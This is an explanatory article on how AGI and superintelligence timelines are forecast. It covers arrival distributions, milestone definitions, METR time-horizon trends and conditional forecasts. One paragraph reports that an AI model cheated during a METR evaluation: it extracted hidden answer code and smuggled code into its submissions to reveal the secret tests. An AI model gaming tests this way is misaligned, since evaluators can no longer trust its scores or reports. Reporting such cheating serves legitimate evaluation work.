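# How to forecast when AGI or superintelligence will arrive

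## What a timeline forecast says and which event it dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. There is no settled method. Forecasters extend measured trends in what AI systems can do, model what might speed up or slow down those trends, look up how often comparable events have happened, and ask experts. Most then adjust the result by judgment. Governments, companies, funders and people choosing careers use these forecasts, and many of their decisions depend on whether the stated level is two years away or twenty.

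Published forecasts give widely different dates. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. In spring 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone can grade such forecasts. Part of the gap is real disagreement about the world, but the two groups also dated different events under different assumptions, and each figure is a single point from a wide spread of possible dates.

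### Reading an arrival distribution

A careful forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the years in which the event could happen, and keeps a share for "never" if that seems possible. The result is an arrival distribution. A forecaster can draw it as a curve whose height shows how probable each year is, or as a running total that climbs from zero and whose height at 2035 is the chance that the event has happened by 2035.

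Forecasters then quote a few points from the curve. The mode is the most probable year, where the first kind of curve peaks. The median is the date when the running total reaches 50%. The p10 and p90 are the dates when it reaches 10% and 90%, and the range between them is the 80% interval.

In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a member of the AI Futures Project, published a distribution of this kind for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The curve peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of the event happening by then. His p10 was 2027, his median was 2030, and his p90 was somewhere after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that,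 and 24% later.

None of these numbers represents the others well. A listener who hears "2028" will think Kokotajlo expects the event by then, though he thought it unlikely to happen before that date. Ord objects to the median because nearly everyone would understand "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond twenty-five.

The split by presidential term also shows how the forecast changes when an early date passes. Suppose January 2029 comes, the event has not happened, and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. He would drop the 28% he had put on earlier dates and scale the remaining 72% up to 100%. The next term's share would rise from 35% to 49% (35 divided by 72), and his median would move from 2030 to about the beginning of 2033. A forecaster's median can therefore slip by more than two years just because the event has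 not happened yet.

Nearly all these curves have a long right tail, partly because the event cannot lie in the past but can lie any distance in the future. The tail is also long because forecasters are mostly unsure about rates, and errors in rates multiply. If someone expects a step to take four years but could be wrong by a factor of two either way, their range runs from two years to eight, so the step could finish two years early or four years late.

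Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) builds this asymmetry into its model of when AI would take over coding. For one step, making an already capable AI coder much faster and cheaper, Lifland's median was 6.9 months and his 80% interval ran from 1 month to 48. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of 1 × 48), so the interval extends about 6 months below it and about 41 months above. Several such steps in a row produce a very long tail. The whole model might also be wrong, and in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland lengthened his forecast for automated coding partly to allow for mistakes he could not identify. His median was mid-2032, with a p10 of mid-2027, five years earlier, and a p90 of 2085, more than fifty years later.

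The mean date is a less reliable summary than the median or other percentiles. It weights each year by its probability, but "never" is not a year, and treating it as infinitely far off makes the mean infinite even if "never" has a probability of only 0.1%. Even without "never", a small chance of a very late date can move the mean a long way. Kokotajlo wrote on 30 December 2025 that he put about 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050. If that 6% all fell in the year 2100, moving it to the year 3000 would make the mean 54 years later (6% of 900) and leave the median unchanged. Percentiles are much less sensitive to late dates, but some may not exist. A forecaster who gives "never" 15% has no p90, and one who gives it more than half has no median.

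Percentiles also let a reader check one statement against another. Kokotajlo's 6% from December does not fit the January curve as Ord reads it, because a p90 after 2050 puts more than 10% of the probability after that year. Either Kokotajlo moved some probability to later dates in the intervening weeks, or the 6% was approximate, as the word "say" before it suggests.

### How newspapers misread *AI 2027*

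The difference between mode and median caused public confusion about *AI 2027* in January 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. The year in the title was the authors' mode, and in November 2025 they added a note saying so and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Yet in an August 2026 podcast episode, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland treated it as debatable whether the scenario's dates were medians or modes.

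At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that gave later dates, and the press reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

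The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It says the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the old mode with the new model's output under median settings. They also mistook the figure on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's own view. Comparing equivalent figures gives a much smaller shift.

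| What one compares | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year, then and now (Kokotajlo) | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, then and now | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI, then and now | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| The old most likely year with the date in Inc | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers had the direction right, and two and a half years is a large revision to make in nine months. The AI Futures Project had put a year in the title of its work, so it could expect people to hold it to that year. It also concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

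Even the rows that compare medians are approximate. The group's record of Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians goes back to 2018, but his 2018 statement was about human-machine parity, the 2020 one about a "point of no return", the 2023 one about the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 one about an "intelligence explosion". These medians can be treated as one series only if he expected all four events at about the same time, which he may well have.

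### Choosing the event

A forecaster therefore has to decide early which event to date. Most forecasts use one of six terms. The definition of transformative AI below follows Ord. The Automated Coder definition comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the same group coined the two terms listed after it.

| Event | Definition | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
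| AGI | AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks | Which humans, which tasks, and at what cost |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress | Which changes count, and how to measure the rate of progress |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | How much better is "much" |
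| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | What a company would really do, since none faces the choice |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | How to compare the research output of two teams, one of them imaginary |
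| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | How many exceptions "virtually" allows |

AGI is the most loosely defined of the six. The AI Futures Project says it has "basically abandon[ed]" the word except as a label for the whole set of milestones. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that AI systems at the time already qualified as AGI. The LEAP survey, according to Lee, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This demanding definition partly explains the panel's late date.

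An exact definition helps less with superintelligence. The AI Futures Project requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This quantifies "much better", but only for tasks with a scale for measuring both gaps, and most professional work has no such scale.

The choice can matter more than any disagreement about evidence. Ajeya Cotra argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She shows this by asking how much output a sector would lose if all its human workers vanished. In farming the answer has always been 100%, however good the tractors, because no machine plants and harvests unattended. From there she marks off three thresholds:

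- Adequacy is the first point at which the machines alone would produce anything, however badly.
- Parity is the first point at which losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output, as it would for anyone trying to win as many chess games as possible per dollar.

For AI research, Cotra guessed that AI would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. The same forecast could therefore put "AI automates AI research" roughly two, four or five years away, depending on which milestone the phrase refers to. The AC milestone is in effect a parity test for coding. Cotra's earlier milestone, "full automation of AI R&D", would be met if firing the leading company's whole technical staff slowed its progress by less than 25%. She calls that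 threshold arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity.

The AI Futures Project changed its milestone between forecasts. The 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic concerned a "superhuman coder". To meet that definition, a company had to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it had research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The AC definition drops those multiples. Lifland estimated that reaching them would take 6.9 months, with a one-in-ten chance of more than four years, so the 2025 forecasts for the superhuman coder have a harder target than the 2026 forecasts for the AC.

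Ord nevertheless defends vague terms. In the Forethought essay, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers see the cloud from the ground and talk about what it will be like to stand inside it, and then above it. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually and then thins, so they can't say at which step they entered the cloud or left it. Yet at some point they were certainly inside it, and later they were certainly above it. The terms were also useful for planning on the ground, where the hikers packed ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view.

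This seems right up to a point, but Ord acknowledges that the concepts are most useful from a distance and least useful at their blurry boundary, where he thinks AI may already be. When Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2070, as it was in 2018, a few years of uncertainty either way about when AI counts as AGI made little difference to any plan. For a forecaster who expects an SAR next year, the period of ambiguity may be longer than the wait. Cotra and Ord do not really disagree here, since terms that were precise enough for the forecasts made in 2018 are too vague for dates in 2027 or 2028.

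### A test for whether the forecast came true

A forecaster also needs a way to find out later whether the forecast was right. The investor Nathan Benaich has published predictions about AI every year since 2018 and graded them the year after, which few others do. He continued the practice on 8 October in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), and *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists nine new forecasts. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase. Another is that a US state will pass a law making businesses accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and doesn't specify what would count as AGI.

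The forecast doesn't define the event it dates or give a probability, and readers can't tell whether the year means "during 2027" or "by 2027". At the end of 2027, one person will be able to point to the *Nature* article to argue that the forecast was right, and another to everything AI still does badly to argue that it was wrong. Nothing in the forecast will show which of them is correct.

The older predictions show what is missing. In 2025 Benaich forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents, while advertising spending on agents reached $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but he could not establish either figure, and he marked the forecast a miss. Without the thresholds he could have called it a hit. A 2018 forecast without numerical thresholds, that deep learning would continue "to dominate the discussion without major alternatives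 appearing", received a "partial", with the comment that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Of the 69 forecasts that the State of AI Report has graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, and nobody could calculate such a record from predictions like the ninth.

Lee argues at length against "AGI 2027" and is fair to the other side. One defence is that the line may be more of a flourish for the report's coming tenth year than a measurement. A second defence is hard to accept. It holds that leaving the term undefined is the honest course because choosing a definition more or less chooses the date, but a forecaster who worries about this can publish several definitions with a date for each, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Lee adds that some of the other eight forecasts will also be awkward to grade. Somebody has to decide what counts as an autonomous AI team "beating"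 human-led research, and a company may not disclose that thieves have copied its most advanced model.

Forecasts from AI companies often need the same clarification. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked out what people would have to observe for the prediction to be true. He also asked what probability the company had in mind, since only some of its statements sounded like more than 50%. He noted that judging the forecast on public evidence could take a while if the most powerful systems stayed inside the company. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when most of its panel agrees that it has, which gives a clear decision even if the panel is wrong.

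### Conditions attached to a forecast

Many headline dates depend on assumptions about other events. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The November forecast of an SAR in 2027 holds only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

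To turn a conditional forecast into a plain one, a reader has to supply the probability of the condition. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The plain probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Accounting for a possible slowdown changes the forecast from likely to slightly less likely than not, even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

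The condition in the LEAP figure is easier to miss. Lee reports that the experts gave an 80% chance that AGI, as judged by the panel itself, would arrive before 2100, and that, assuming it does, their median date was 2050. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median is some years later.

A forecast is also harder to grade when it depends on a condition. In the post that forecasts an SAR in 2027, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the companies did pause in the spring, the forecast would no longer apply, and nobody could say whether it had been right. This is a reasonable way to forecast, because people deciding whether to pause need to know what would happen without a pause. But a reader should not treat the date as an unconditional prediction.

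### From a capability to its effects

Finally, a forecaster has to settle whether the date is for a capability or for one of its effects. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that people discussing timelines are often talking about different things. He distinguishes the development of a system with particular abilities, an impact in the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. These events could be weeks or years apart.

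The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies will have certain capabilities internally. Lifland and Jurkovic asked when the leading developer would have a superhuman coder internally, and allowed a median of 1.2 months, with an upper end of 6, for the gap between a company's best private model and its best public one. Ord, by contrast, dates AI's effects. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is already doubling the pace of science and technology. His median for it is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. Kokotajlo's 2030 refers to a different event, so the two men may disagree by less than eight years, because some of the gap may be the time that Ord's event needs after Kokotajlo's has happened.

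In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes AI research from AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and mines behind AI. AI could surpass people at research while production still depended on human physical labor. Closing that gap would require building and deploying a great many robots, and how long that would take is uncertain. She expects the research milestones to come first and to speed up the rest.

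The most useful date to forecast depends on who will use the forecast. A company guarding its models against theft needs to know when a dangerous capability will first exist on its own servers, even if the public hears of it months later. A labour ministry can work from a later date, when employers have put the systems to use. Someone hoping to change how the transition goes needs the date of Mowshowitz's point of no return, which is harder to observe than the other two dates and which few forecasters have tried to estimate.

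## Extending a measured trend to a date

Once a forecaster has chosen an event, the simplest way to date it is to find a measure that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it is rising, and calculate when it will reach the level the event requires. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published since March 2025. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

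In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that AI agents usually had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, so it chose to measure task length.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR has kept its main steps. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking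 the task for errors.

METR then runs the model on the same tasks, usually six times each. A program known as a scaffold gives the model its tools, and an automatic test decides whether each attempt succeeded. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success P to the length of the task T:

P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

Here k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when T equals H. The curve is a smooth fit to very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on only some attempts.

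The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings in 32 months, which is about five months per doubling. METR's line through all the leading models since 2023 is somewhat steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

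A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear growth and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, but the exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate its ceiling, so tiny changes in the data would move the estimate enormously. Because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, a forecaster can't tell from the fit whether growth is about to slow.

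### Doubling times from different models and tasks

Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and thought progress might have sped up in 2024. For the January 2026 revision, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, and remeasured 14 models. The table gives its estimates in days, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

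| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top right figure isn't an independent check on the one beside it, because METR kept the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

A forecaster who starts the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 gets a doubling time less than half as long. The difference could be a real acceleration or noise, since a later start leaves fewer models to fit. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the long run.

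The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell by a fifth between the two columns, largely because METR had changed the tasks. The new collection lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR says the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revision measured a slightly different trend.

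On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. The longer tasks did not reveal a slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's earlier estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023.

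Two outside analyses tested how much the trend depends on METR's statistics. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the calculation in late November with the human times treated as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could still differ from the published one. METR has not released the data needed to test this.

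The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), found that some doublings of the time horizon are much easier than others. It estimated how hard 228 tasks were for AI, using 26 systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed that easy range in 2023 and 2024, which probably makes any trend line that starts in those years too steep. The easy range can't explain progress since then, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and their horizons have kept doubling quickly.

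### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, then

time until arrival = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. If the present horizon is 40 hours (a working week) and the target is 2,000 hours (a working year), the target is 50 times the present horizon, which is log₂ 50, or about 5.64, doublings away. The table multiplies this number by each doubling time and counts forward from November 2026.

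| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, January 2026 revision | 16 | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | 20 | Summer 2028 |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, January 2026 revision | 24 | Late 2028 |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025, as METR rounds it | 40 | Spring 2030 |

The last row uses a rounded figure. The underlying 196 days is nearer to six and a half months, and it gives 36 months instead of 40. METR fits its line to release dates, so the count should begin on the release date of the model with the 40-hour horizon, not the date the measurement was published.

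*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, applies the same calculation to horizons of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. It refits the line to 10,000 random samples of the models and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the dates on which the line crosses each target. The paper notes that this range reflects which models happened to be in the sample and leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. It calls the results an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues".

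A fuller range would also allow for error in the present horizon. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times, if it were as large as the typical difference between two people, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. If today's true horizon is 92 hours and the doubling time is 89 days, the trend reaches 2,000 hours in 13 months. If the true horizon is 17 hours and the doubling time is 196 days, it takes 44 months. That gives a range from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030, which still depends on the line staying straight and on 2,000 hours being the right target.

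### Errors in the present horizon

Each factor of ten between the present horizon and the target takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling and almost two years at seven months. An uncertain starting point can therefore shift the forecast about as much as a disputed doubling time, and the starting point became very uncertain during 2026.

The main cause was that METR's tasks had become too easy. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by spring the best models were solving nearly all of them. Since May, METR's dashboard has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the January tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval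 is twelve times the bottom, which at the current rate changes the arrival date by more than a year. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

Human timings also get scarcer as tasks get longer, because few people will spend weeks on a test problem. Of the 31 tasks in the January revision that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates. The "working week" at the start of the example above is therefore largely an estimate of how long people would have taken.

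Even the measured times for people are debatable. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%, enough to bring a forecast forward by one or two months at the current rate. But METR suspects its times are too long, because the people it hires are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would finish sooner.

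A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Software and human reviewers look for such attempts, and METR changes the score when they find one. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR reported that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting them all as failures may understate its ability, since a model that cheats on a task could sometimes have solved it honestly.

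### Success half the time, or more often

Few employers would assign week-long tasks to someone who finished only half of them, so many forecasters prefer the 80% horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. In the formula for the success curve, P is 80% when (T/H)^k is one quarter, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Reaching any target at 80% then takes two more doublings than reaching it at 50%, or about seven more months at the current rate.

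The gap between the two levels depends on the shape of the curve, and the shape matters more at high reliability. Toby Ord considers a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it, or about six doublings behind.

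METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty tests could distort the result. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects this to hold for higher success rates too. If that is right, a stricter standard delays the forecast date by a fixed number of months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the delay is much longer and still growing. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete work inside the companies. By Faisal's account, Naam put the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were roughly nine hours for OpenAI's and six hours for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long.

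If the ratio stayed at 33, the formula would still work, and the date would be five doublings later, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If so, METR's doubling time is wrong for office work, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

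The comparison has weak points. METR had not measured these models, so Naam inferred their METR horizons from scores on a different index. The 80% level is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible or too vague to satisfy, even a perfect worker can't succeed more than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon falls to nearly zero. Naam discusses both objections in an addendum. A few months of data from two companies can't establish a growth rate, but OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks.

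### Which horizon would count as AGI

The formula requires a target horizon, and nobody has shown that any particular horizon corresponds to AGI. Kwa and colleagues instead forecast when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person a month, and predicted that it would be within five years. Their best model had a horizon of 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours was 6.5 doublings away, which at seven months each would take just under four years, until early 2029. From a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, that target is about seven months away.

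Someone who regards AGI as a worker who can be left alone with a project might choose a year-long task as the target. A longer target delays the forecast date only a little. A forty-year career is about 80,000 hours, which is only 11 doublings from 40 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling the trend reaches that length in early 2030.

A larger difficulty is that a horizon applies only to a particular kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR measured horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for another type of work is a thousandth as long as for METR's tasks, that work is ten doublings behind, or three years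 at the current rate and almost six at the old one. AGI has to cover nearly all cognitive tasks, so its date depends on the slowest fields.

METR's software tasks are also tidier than ordinary software jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents succeeded substantially less often when it judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

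### Tasks that need judgment

Automatic scoring may also make the trend steeper than it would be for other work. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a program can check the answer. All of METR's tasks were of this kind, as Ord pointed out in 2025, so they resemble the tasks models are trained on.

To find out, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments less well than people did. That task resembles a collection of rated conceptual arguments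 that METR had used in September to test two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The models are improving at these tasks as well. Faisal reports that METR graded Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still wouldn't have used any of the designs, so the bar was evidently lower than practical usefulness.

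A forecaster can do little with these results except widen the range of dates. There are few such tasks, so one lucky or unlucky task design could change the overall result. The grades also have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

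The models' weakness in judgment matters most for forecasts about AI research, which involves deciding which questions are worth pursuing. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR saw the model choose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first in an open-ended research task. Models could keep doubling their horizon on well-specified software tasks while remaining poor judges of what software to write. Their judgment may also be improving just as quickly from a lower starting point, in which case the date for AI researchers would be some months later and the trend would still be a rough guide. One year of grades on a few tasks is consistent with both possibilities.

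### Other trends people extend

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Because the index doesn't depend on one set of tasks, it can still distinguish between models after any single test has become too easy, as METR's did in 2026. It also covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks do.

The index is less useful for setting a date because its points have no everyday meaning. People can imagine a task that takes a year, but nobody knows how many points AGI would need. Some forecasters, including Naam, get around this by matching index scores to time horizons for models that have both, but the result has the weaknesses of both measures. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the units of every measure of AI ability are hard to interpret. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere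 on the thermometer, but there is no reason to think that one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of a time horizon, is always the same improvement. Whether AI progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

People also use the index to look for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal version rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the growth rate is rising, the arrival formula gives dates that are too late. But when Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several public measures, it found it in only three, and these were concentrated in programming and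 mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Company revenue avoids the problem of artificial tests, since customers pay only for what they find worth buying, including work that needs judgment. By the same arithmetic, a company that took in $50 billion a year and doubled its revenue every six months would reach $5 trillion after 6.6 doublings, in about 40 months. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits. If rivals halve their prices, a company's revenue can fall while its models improve, and a company that keeps its best model for its own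 research earns nothing directly from it. A forecaster must also decide what revenue implies AGI, which is no easier than choosing a horizon. Some forecasters instead extend the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to the event they want to date but requires a model of how faster programming feeds back into AI progress.

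## Judging whether the trend will continue

The arrival formula assumes that AI will keep improving at its present rate. Most forecasters start from that assumption because the trend has outlasted many predictions of its end. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin points out that people have been predicting since 2022 that AI progress was about to stall, and it never did. Opinion has swung much more than the measurements. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. But the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at roughly the same rate since the autumn of 2024.

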